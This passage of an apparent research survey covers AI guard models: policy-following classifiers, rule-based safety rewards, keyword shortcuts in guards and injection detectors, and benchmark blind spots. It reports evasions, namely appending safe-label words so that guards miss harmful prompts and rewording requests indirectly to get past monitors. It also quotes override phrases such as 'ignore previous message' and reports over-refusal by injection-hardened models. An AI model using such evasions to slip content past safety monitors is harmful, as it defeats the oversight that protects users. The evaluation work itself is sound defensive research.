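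This trains the model to label a request for a bomb recipe "safe" if the list has no category for weapons. It doesn't train the model to follow a new definition of the weapons category, because the definitions stayed the same throughout. A model could learn to match topics to category names without using the written definitions to decide what counts as a violation.

### Training on contradictory policies

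Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, addressed this by changing the definitions too. For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive versions. For some, they wrote further versions that differed in one detail, such as whether a particular group was protected. The same post could then violate one policy but not another, so no fixed idea of hate speech would fit all the labels.

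The method needs policies that leave little room for interpretation. The researchers used a language model to reword each policy, labelled posts under both wordings with an automated tool based on GPT-4, and reviewed the disagreements by hand. They revised each policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9.

CoPE has 9 billion parameters and answers with a single token in under 200 milliseconds. On posts and policy variants held out from training, its F1 for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, an outside benchmark, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84% and Llama Guard 3 scored 83%. CoPE's lead on the internal test may therefore come partly from being trained on policies and labels in the team's style.

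For harassment, three models given the same policies and posts produced very different results, which no one could have predicted from the policy text. GPT-4o found only 17% of the violations but raised no false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B found 87%, but only 35% of the posts it flagged were violations. CoPE found 78%, and 69% of the posts it flagged were violations.

### Reasoning from a policy: gpt-oss-safeguard

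OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a policy and a text, reason step by step, and output a decision. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating without collecting any labelled posts. If the forum changed its rules, it would edit the policy. With a traditional classifier, it would have to relabel examples and retrain, because such a classifier learns the policy only from the labels.

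The models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching correct judgements by human experts. So although the policy can be replaced, the models still learned to apply policies from labelled examples.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which a model receives several policies at once and must classify the text correctly under all of them. It also reports F1 scores on public datasets.

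| Model | Correct under every policy | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can score low in the first column even if it judges most individual policies correctly. If a test used five policies and errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47% overall. Practice at applying policies seems to matter more than model size here. It raised the smaller model's score by 11.5 points, whereas moving from the smaller to the larger safeguard model added 2.7.

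OpenAI has also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A fixed classifier may therefore be better for a complex risk with a stable definition.

Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, as much as 16% of the total in some recent OpenAI launches. For biology and self-harm, the company reduces this by using small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews. As with a blocklist in front of a learned filter, editing the policy can't help with text that these classifiers don't pass on.

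### Labels as input in a small model

GLiGuard, the small guard model by Zaratiana and colleagues, also receives its categories as input, but it doesn't reason or write anything. Its input starts with a schema that lists tasks and their possible labels, with a special marker before each label. An encoder processes the schema and the text together, and a small network turns the encoder's output at each marker into a score for that label. A developer can leave out a task by deleting it from the schema.

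GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters. Its average F1 was 87.7 on harmful prompts and 82.7 on harmful responses. The best scores among six larger guards were 89.4 and 84.1, respectively. GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to process a short text, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B.

There is less evidence that the model can follow a changed policy. The researchers trained it on WildGuardMix's training data, to which GPT-4.1 added harm categories and jailbreak strategies, and they leave broader tests on other schemas to future work. A developer can use the format to write a new category, but the model may not apply it correctly.

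Ghosh and colleagues tested guards trained on Aegis 2.0 on new categories: financial, legal and medical advice, and requests for explicit images. They wrote synthetic prompts for each. F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Adding dialogues in which a chatbot had to keep to specified topics to the training data raised the range to between 0.75 and 0.94, so training on topic instructions also helped the guards apply new safety categories.

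### Rule-based rewards

A policy can also supply the reward for training a chatbot. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues (2024) broke OpenAI's policy into propositions, or yes-or-no statements about a response, such as that it apologises, is judgemental, or contains disallowed content. A language model grades each statement.

Written rules then rank the possible combinations. For a request that the chatbot should firmly refuse, a short apology and a statement that it can't help rank highest. Each undesirable quality, such as a judgemental tone, lowers the score by one point. A refusal that still contains disallowed content ranks lowest, so a chatbot can't pass by apologising and then answering, as it could with string matching.

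The final reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ adds the graded propositions to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only for helpfulness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the added part as a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y)=r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the grade for proposition $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights to pairs of responses that the rules had ranked, using the hinge loss

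$$\max\bigl(0,\;1+r_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{worse}})-r_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\bigr).$$

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 2.0 and a refusal 0.5. With a weight of −2 for disallowed content and +1.5 for a statement of inability, the totals are 0 for the answer and 2.0 for the refusal, so the loss is zero. If a judgemental tone has a weight of −0.8, an otherwise identical judgemental refusal gets 1.2. That is 0.8 below the polite refusal, which leaves a loss of 0.2, so training lowers the weight for judgemental language further.

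The resulting chatbot scored 97.1 on an F1 measure of how well it avoided both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. A baseline trained on human feedback scored 91.7.

Separate propositions make mistakes easier to find, because a team can compare the grader's answers with people's on one narrow question at a time. To change the policy, the team edits the rules and refits a small set of weights, though it must then retrain the chatbot. But if the grader fails to detect disallowed content in disguised wording, no choice of weights will penalise that content reliably.

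### Verdicts when the policy changes

Researchers can test whether a classifier follows its policy by keeping the text fixed and changing the rule so that the correct verdict changes. Even a small change to the rule can do this. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tries to use a tool and fails, which violates a ban on attempting the operation but not a ban on completing it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image guards on pairs of policies that require different verdicts on the same image, and gives credit only if the guard is correct under both, which is impossible for a guard that ignores the policy.

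Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that violated a rule and removed only that rule from the policy. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model made for custom policies. They also built their own guard model, LPG, which compresses its reasoning into a few internal steps and then outputs the violated rule. LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B when it wrote out its reasoning.

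Sadhu and colleagues later ran a similar test on LPG with different cases. They also replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct. The correct verdict after the change is "safe" in every row, so a perfect reader would score 100%.

| Model | Change to the policy | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Violated rule removed | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | Violated rule removed | 82% |
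| DynaGuard-8B | Violated rule removed | 36% |
| LPG-4B | Violated rule removed | 44.5% |
| LPG-4B | Violated rule replaced with a permissive one | 7.1% |

DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when Li and colleagues reordered the rules. They conclude that specialised training had eroded its ability to reason about policies. That may be right, but the general-purpose model also differs from DynaGuard in size. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy, which suggests that it often failed to flag violations.

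LPG's 7.1% stands out because the guard correctly cited the position of the relevant rule 91–95% of the time. The guard seems to have found the rule on the right subject, but its verdict seems to have depended little on what the rule permitted. An auditor who saw the citation would still reasonably assume that the rule had determined the verdict.

The test was difficult, however. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The alternative rule swaps the two limits. Simplified checks on a dormant retail account holding $2,500 violate the original rule but are allowed under the alternative. A guard could take both rules into account and still fail to match the account type to the right limit. The 7.1% therefore doesn't show how LPG would respond to a simpler reversal, such as a rule that permits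 profanity instead of banning it.

Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets of this kind, each with two rules and two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B scored an AUROC of 0.507, close to guessing, when it had to answer in one token. When it could reason step by step, it reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets and got all four combinations right in about three quarters of them. This was one model with one prompt, but it suggests that supplying the policy is not enough if the model can't reason before answering. The benchmark results don't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers.

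Larger general-purpose models respond more clearly to a change in the policy as a whole. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models judge the actions of AI agents under a strict policy and a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. The wording therefore influenced the judges, but the changes were not necessarily correct, because a judge that became more lenient about everything would produce the same pattern.

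Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, as three annotators confirmed. Some verdicts changed even when a judge received an identical prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts for three of the judges, and rearranging sentences changed an extra 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. For each judge, the strict-to-lenient change altered at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite, so the figures don't support the researchers' description of the judges as reacting about equally strongly to real and cosmetic changes. Still, an extra error on one case in ten is a serious problem for a policy that people edit often.

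The largest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning than when the same prompt was repeated. Switching between the strict and lenient policies changed 59% of its verdicts. More capable judges may therefore be less sensitive to wording, though a result from one model is weak evidence.

When a guard misses a harmful text, a developer can find out whether the policy or the guard is at fault by adding a sentence to the policy that plainly covers the case. If the guard then flags the text, the policy had a gap, and the developer should check that the new sentence also works on other wordings of the text. If the guard still misses it, the problem lies in what the guard learned, and it probably needs different training or more reasoning before it answers.

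## How far finished classifiers still depend on keywords

A guard model can depend on particular words even if nobody gave it a word list. To test for this, researchers find words associated with one label in the training data, then change the words of a test prompt while keeping its meaning or label fixed. If the verdict changes, the model depends on the words.

### Scoring words by their labels

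A common score for the first step is local mutual information (LMI). For a word $w$ and a label $y$,

$$\text{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

$p(w,y)$ is the share of all word occurrences that are word $w$ in text with label $y$, $p(y\mid w)$ is the share of occurrences of $w$ that have that label, and $p(y)$ is the label's share of all occurrences. The logarithm is positive if the word occurs with the label more often than words do on average. The first factor gives common words more weight.

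Suppose a dataset has a million word occurrences, half of them in safe prompts. "How" occurs 10,000 times, 9,000 of them in safe prompts, so its LMI with the safe label is $0.009\times\log(0.9/0.5)=0.0053$. "Tekken", the name of a video game, occurs 100 times, always in safe prompts, so its LMI is $0.0001\times\log 2=0.00007$. "How" scores about 76 times higher, even though "Tekken" predicts the label perfectly.

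LMI therefore finds the words that could have most influenced training. It is less suited to finding traces of a blocklist, because many blocklisted words are rare and can rank low even if they appear only in examples labeled harmful.

### WildGuard's question words

In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) used local mutual information (LMI) to measure how strongly words and punctuation were tied to labels in WildGuard's training data. The five items most strongly tied to the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Many of the prompts are synthetic, and the safe ones tend to be questions while the harmful ones tend to be commands. For example, one safe prompt asks how to crush the competition, and one harmful prompt is an instruction to write a blog post that shames a teenager.

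The researchers tested whether guards use such words by randomly combining between 1 and 100 of the 100 words most strongly associated with the harmful label. These prompts, such as "controversial target from against", mean nothing, so they counted every flag as an error. WildGuard and NemoGuard, NVIDIA's guard trained on Aegis data, generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which did not happen with prompts made of random words.

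In one test, researchers appended words tied to the safe label to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard then missed as many as 135 of them and WildGuard 20. Based on their recall on the unaltered prompts, NemoGuard had missed about 40 without the added words and WildGuard about 5. The added words lowered NemoGuard's recall from 94% to 80% and WildGuard's from 99% to 97%.

These inputs are meaningless strings, so they have no obviously correct label, and a developer might prefer a guard that flags a string of alarming words. The results show that words can influence the verdict without a sentence around them, but a guard could respond to such words and still classify ordinary sentences mostly by meaning.

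The test sets of ordinary prompts give a more mixed picture. The researchers ran six guards on six test sets, and five of the six had their lowest precision on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful. For WildGuard, they also measured what share of each prompt consisted of words tied to either label:

| Prompts | Words tied to "safe" | Words tied to "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard training data, safe | 33.0% | 16.5% |
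| WildGuard training data, harmful | 9.6% | 34.4% |
| OR-Bench, safe | 14.6% | 29.8% |
| OR-Bench, harmful | 18.4% | 28.3% |
| XSTest, safe | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| XSTest, harmful | 36.2% | 13.5% |

WildGuard's precision was 39.9% on OR-Bench, where the safe prompts resemble harmful training prompts in vocabulary, and 98.4% on XSTest, where they resemble safe training prompts. Tasawong and colleagues take this as evidence that WildGuard depends on keywords.

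WildGuard's results on the harmful XSTest prompts fit that view less well. These prompts have even more question words than the safe ones, so a guard that relied mainly on such words would have labeled most of them safe. WildGuard caught 91.5%, so it must have used something else, which could be the meaning or more specific words that are not in the top-100 lists.

### Subtracting the effect of the words

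Tasawong and colleagues then tried to correct WildGuard without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which keeps the keywords but should destroy the meaning, and ran the guard on the result. They treated that score as the effect of the words alone and subtracted part of it from the original score:

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(x)=f(x)-\alpha\lambda\,f(\text{shuffled }x).$$

Here $f$ is the guard's raw score, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\lambda$ depends on the share of keywords.

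Suppose a positive score means "harmful" and $\alpha\lambda$ is 0.5. A question about killing a Python process scores 0.6, and its shuffled version scores 1.6. The corrected score is $0.6 - 0.5 \times 1.6 = -0.2$, which removes the false alarm. With the same shuffled score, a clear threat that scores 3.0 drops to 2.2 and still counts as harmful, but a vaguer threat that scores 0.7 drops to −0.1, and the guard misses it.

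The same thing happened on the real test sets. The figures below are averages over all six.

| Correction for words tied to "harmful" | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6 |
| $\alpha=0.4$ | 92.2% | 71.5% | 80.5 |
| $\alpha=0.8$ | 89.1% | 73.9% | 80.8 |
| $\alpha=1.0$ | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2 |

If these averages described a single test set with 1,000 harmful prompts, the full correction would remove about 129 false alarms and cause the classifier to miss 73 more harmful prompts.

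The researchers conclude that the keywords had been helping as well as hurting. If they had been pure noise, discounting them should have raised precision without lowering recall. A word that is harmless in itself is still evidence of harm if it is more common in harmful text. Using that evidence will make a guard right more often, unless the guard can already classify every prompt correctly from its meaning.

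However, the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Subtracting a positive number from the scores of suspicious prompts works much like raising the threshold, which also trades recall for precision. Shuffling a prompt's words also leaves some of its meaning intact, since most people could guess what "person a kill I can how" means. The correction may therefore have removed some of the score that came from understanding the prompt, as well as the part that came from keywords.

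The reverse correction supports this doubt. Discounting words tied to the safe label raised recall only to 95.0%, while precision fell to 65.1% and F1 to 77.2. Averaged over the six test sets, those words made up 13.9% of the safe prompts and 13.9% of the harmful ones. Taken together, they carried almost no information about the label in those sets, so the loss of real evidence can hardly explain the lower precision. Words tied to the harmful label were slightly more informative, at 27.7% of harmful prompts and 25.3% of safe ones. Comparing the corrected and uncorrected guards at equal recall would show how much of the gain a threshold change alone could match.

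### Harmless prompts with trigger words

A more natural test uses sensible, harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, so any prompt the classifier flags is a false positive. A simple example would be a programmer's question about overriding a method. The NotInject dataset groups such prompts by whether they contain one, two or three words common in prompt injections.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on NotInject. They also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Each range in the last column covers several sizes of the same guard.

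| Guard model | NotInject, 1 trigger | 2 triggers | 3 triggers | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0–10.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 19.8–31.9% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 26.7–72.1% |

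Six of the eight classifiers made more errors on prompts with three triggers than on prompts with one, but the counts are small. Each group has 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's rise from 0% to 3.5% is only four errors. Only Granite Guardian's increase, from 2 errors to 12, is large enough on its own that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The low rates also don't rule out keyword dependence in these guards. Their makers trained them to detect harmful content in general, which was unlikely to teach them the vocabulary of prompt injection. On PHTest, where the alarming words are about violence and crime, WildGuard flagged 23% of the harmless prompts. A fair test of keyword dependence has to use words that the classifier is likely to have learned.

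ShieldGemma got good results simply because it flags little content of any kind. Two of its three sizes averaged an F1 of about 36 on tests of real harm, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard.

LLaDA-Guard is more interesting, because it learned from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, the same data that trained WildGuard and NemoGuard. It doesn't predict a label directly. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in when told that the text is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe:

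$$s(x)=\log p(x\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(x\mid\text{safe}).$$

An ordinary guard can fit its training labels by finding one telling phrase and ignoring the rest of the prompt. Lek and colleagues argue that their method discourages this, since every word contributes to the score. A positive score means "unsafe".

One experiment revealed XSTest prompts a tenth at a time and recalculated the verdict at each step. Harm scores from WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from low to near-certain when an alarming fragment appeared, whereas LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. In one prompt, moving the phrase "credit card details" could reverse some guards' verdicts.

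The scoring method may not be responsible, because LLaDA-Guard also differs from WildGuard in its base model and data mixture. When Lek and colleagues made the same model predict the label directly, its average F1 on five tests of harm fell by about four points, but that comparison didn't include NotInject or PHTest.

### Detectors trained on prompt injections

Detectors that specialise in prompt injection have much higher error rates. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five of them on 113 harmless prompts, first with three trigger words in each prompt and then with those words removed. The prompts are apparently the same as those in NotInject's three-trigger group. The first column shows how often each detector flagged 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts.

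| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with triggers | Same prompts, triggers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues say that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure appears to come from comparing the first two columns, where Lakera Guard's rate rises by 49 percentage points. But the prompts in those columns differ in much more than their trigger words, and each prompt in the second column has three trigger words, not one.

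The last two columns give a better estimate because only the trigger words differ between them. Removing those words lowered ProtectAI's rate by 30 points but Lakera Guard's by only 11, so most of Lakera Guard's errors on these prompts must have another cause, such as topic or phrasing. Deepset's rate hardly changed. It flagged most harmless prompts with or without trigger words, which is a more basic failure than keyword dependence.

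Some developers train the chatbot itself to resist injections instead of adding a detector. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), Li and Zhao tested such models on 61 harmless technical texts with phrases like "override timeout settings". Four of the models refused none of the texts before this training and between 25% and 71% after it. A fifth, Meta SecAlign, had a false refusal rate of 0.2%. One error in 61 texts would be 1.6%, so this figure presumably comes from a different set, but it suggests that training against injections doesn't have to cause these errors.

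In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared a hand-written detector with three that they had trained on labelled data. The hand-written detector used keywords and regular expressions for things like override phrases and attempts to extract the system prompt. They ran all four on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects.

| Detector | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
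|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 22.9% |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 38.3% |

On the ordinary test set, the patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks while the trained detectors caught nearly all, so the detectors had learned far more about attacks than the patterns covered. The detectors also flagged more of the harmless prompts.

They can't have inherited this from the patterns, because Shire and Kim didn't use the patterns to choose or label the training data. A more likely reason is that people who discuss attacks use the same words as attackers. In the word-count model, "disregard", "instructions", "hidden" and "system" all counted strongly towards an attack. Words for overriding instructions occurred in 22.7% of the harmless prompts from public datasets. The model gave a 72% probability of attack to a question asking why the phrase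 "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

Phrasing also mattered. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the prompts from public datasets that contained phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the rest.

### Probes that count words

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) suggests that even probes, which take a language model's internal activity as input, can depend on keywords. Its linear probes separated malicious from harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but the AUROC fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most telling words.

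A score below 0.10 shows that the probe depended strongly on those words, but it is also much worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. The probe usually ranked malicious prompts below harmless ones, so reversing its verdicts would give a very good detector. It still had some information that separated the two kinds of prompt, but it applied the wrong rule to it. Perhaps the malicious prompts, without their telltale words, resembled the probe's harmless training examples more than the harmless test prompts did.

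Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, could do nearly as well as their probes. On test data from the same sources as the training data, the probes were more than 98% accurate and the naive Bayes classifier was usually more than 95% accurate.

A further experiment separated the effect of sentence form from that of vocabulary. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. For two of the datasets, GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests in a different form, and the probes correctly passed 83–100% of them. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in those datasets were phrased. They also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest,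 which suggests that alarming words had an effect too.

A probe may rely on such cues because they are enough to separate the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. Wang and colleagues took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, so both style and vocabulary revealed the label. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) instead trained probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words occur in safe and unsafe prompts. He tested each probe on kinds of prompt left out of its training.

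| Test set | Best text-only classifier, AUROC | Probes on four models, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 |
| OR-Bench | 0.640 | 0.669 to 0.840 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly used more than the words, but on OR-Bench one of them had an advantage of only 0.03. They also flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Balancing the vocabulary seems to have helped, although Tsatsos and Wang's team also used different language models and took activations from different layers.

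*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. It reports that a linear probe can recover harmful intent in 12 models and on three harm benchmarks that it wasn't trained on. The probe has therefore probably learned more than the style of one dataset, but it may still rely on words common to harmful requests across datasets.

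### Three origins of keyword dependence

A classifier can come to depend on a word for at least three reasons, and only one of them is a seed rule.

One possible cause of keyword dependence is a hand-written rule used to build the training data, such as a word list for choosing posts or a template for writing attacks. The best evidence for this is still Yin and Zubiaga's work on the older hate speech datasets. Injection detectors may be a newer case. Li and colleagues describe their training data as dominated by overt attacks, including handcrafted variations on "ignore previous message". But they tested finished systems and didn't vary the training data, so it is plausible but not shown that those templates cause the detectors' trigger-word errors.

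Keyword dependence can also come from sentence patterns in the data. "What" and "How" point towards the safe label in WildGuard's training data because the safe prompts in its synthetic data are mostly questions. A blocklist can't be the source, since nobody would block these words and a blocklist would link them to the unsafe label. Somebody wrote the instructions for generating the prompts, but the pattern could appear without any instruction asking for it. Wang and colleagues' bread example supports the same explanation for probes, though their data were not all synthetic. The refusal wording that misled WildGuard is a similar case in responses.

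The third origin is a true correlation between words and harm. Threats contain "kill" more often than other text does, and injections more often contain "disregard". Every match that Shire and Kim's hand-written patterns made on the ordinary test set was an attack. The harmless security prompts contained no attacks, so any match there was a false positive, and words that had been good evidence on the test set were misleading. The trade-off in Tasawong and colleagues' correction also fits this origin, although a shift in threshold could produce much of it.

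The word "ignore" is common in real injections, in the templates that people write to imitate them, and in the commands that a language model generates from those templates. A test that shows only that a detector responds to "ignore" can't show which of these sources it learned that response from.

### An experiment to isolate inheritance

To show that a classifier inherits its dependence on keywords from a seed rule, researchers would need to change only the rule. They could start with a large pool of posts labelled by people and two word lists with no words in common. They would use each list to select a training set from the pool, with the same number of harmful and harmless posts. They would then train the same model on each set several times, using different random seeds.

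For the test, they would take other harmful posts that contain words from only one of the lists. Let $R_{AB}$ be the recall of the classifier trained with list A on posts with words from list B, and define the other three combinations in the same way. The inherited effect is then

$$I=\tfrac12\bigl[(R_{AA}-R_{BA})+(R_{BB}-R_{AB})\bigr].$$

Here are some invented results:

| Training set chosen with | Recall on posts with A's words | Recall on posts with B's words |
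|---|---|---|
| List A | 95% | 70% |
| List B | 65% | 90% |

In this example, $I=\tfrac12(30+20)=25$ percentage points. If posts with B's words were harder to recognise, both classifiers would do worse on them and $I$ would stay the same. If the model no longer depended on its keyword list at all, $I$ would be close to zero. True correlations between words and harm would largely cancel out, because both training sets come from the same pool.

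A third classifier, trained on randomly selected posts with the same balance of labels, would help measure blind spots. If it caught more of the harmful posts that contain no word from either list, the other two probably missed those posts because their lists did. The researchers could measure false alarms the same way, using harmless posts that contain words from each list.

Several published comparisons use part of this design. Razo and Kübler's comparison of sampling methods includes the equivalents of $R_{AA}$ and $R_{BB}$ but not the two cross terms.

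In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same guard design separately on three datasets and reported how each version performed on all three. The table gives F1 for harmful prompts.

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
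| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on its own dataset. From these F1 scores, $I$ is 6 points for Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, 11 for Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat, and 15 for WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. The datasets differ in source, style and definition of harm as well as in how their makers chose examples, so any seed rule could account for only a small share of $I$.

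Shire and Kim's retraining experiment is the most tightly controlled of these comparisons. They trained DistilBERT and DeBERTa five times on the original data and five times with 419 added harmless prompts that contained security vocabulary, keeping all other settings the same. They wrote some of the harmless test prompts in a style similar to the added prompts and took the rest from public datasets.

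| Detector | Written prompts flagged, before and after | Public prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1%, 0.1% | 31.4%, 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4%, 1.2% | 46.1%, 39.0% |

The new examples almost eliminated errors on prompts that resembled them but had little or no effect on DeBERTa's errors on other prompts. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts could be due to chance. Adding between 100 and 419 prompts made no consistent difference to results on the public prompts.

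This shows that a small change in the training data can cause or remove keyword errors in an otherwise identical classifier. It doesn't measure what the detector inherits from the selection of attacks, because the researchers added counterexamples without changing that selection. To measure this, they could keep the harmless prompts fixed and replace the attacks that contain "ignore" or "disregard" with the same number that contain neither word. Retraining would then show whether the false alarms on those words disappear and whether the detector starts to miss attacks that use them.

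## Why test scores hide inherited gaps, and what exposes and repairs them

Reading a classifier's weights doesn't reveal its gaps the way reading a blocklist does. A gap shows up only when someone tests the classifier on text that falls into it, and a test set with the same selection bias as the rule contains little such text. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, scored 98% on a test set made up largely of papers from the collection that supplied its terms. Adding a few other texts doesn't help much. If 10% of the harmful test items lack a listed word and the classifier misses all of them but catches 95% of the rest, its recall is still 85.5%, which an ordinary imperfect classifier might also score.

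Public benchmarks can hide gaps too, if developers have trained on similar prompts. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's injection detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation. However, JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, both harmful and harmless, so a detector built for injections could fail on it without having memorised anything.

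*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 57.2 points lower on newly written prompts than on public benchmarks. Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points, but this may reflect a tendency to flag prompts readily rather than better judgement, since it also flagged more harmless prompts than any other guard in the tests by Lek and colleagues. The public prompts stated the harm openly, while the new ones embedded it in a context. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, or it may depend on open wording. Separating these explanations requires changing the wording while keeping the request the same.

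### The same request at three levels of directness

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used three versions each of 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The indirect version only implies the request's aim, the direct version states it, and the blunt version states it without softening it. One of the three is the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Automated judges checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

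Karne sent every version eight times to a chatbot, Gemma-4-31B-IT, and counted a request as answered if the chatbot complied at least once. The chatbot answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and for 297 of these (86%), two automated graders both found a harmful answer. This suggests that the indirect requests were not simply milder ones that were reasonable to answer.

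Karne then ran four guard models on the requests, setting each threshold so that the model flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat.

| Guard model | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | AUROC, indirect requests | Recall, indirect requests the chatbot refused | Recall, indirect requests the chatbot answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
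| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

The last column matters most, because flagging a request that the chatbot would have refused anyway adds little protection. Llama Guard 3 missed 96% of the indirect requests that the chatbot answered, although it would score very well on a benchmark of blunt requests.

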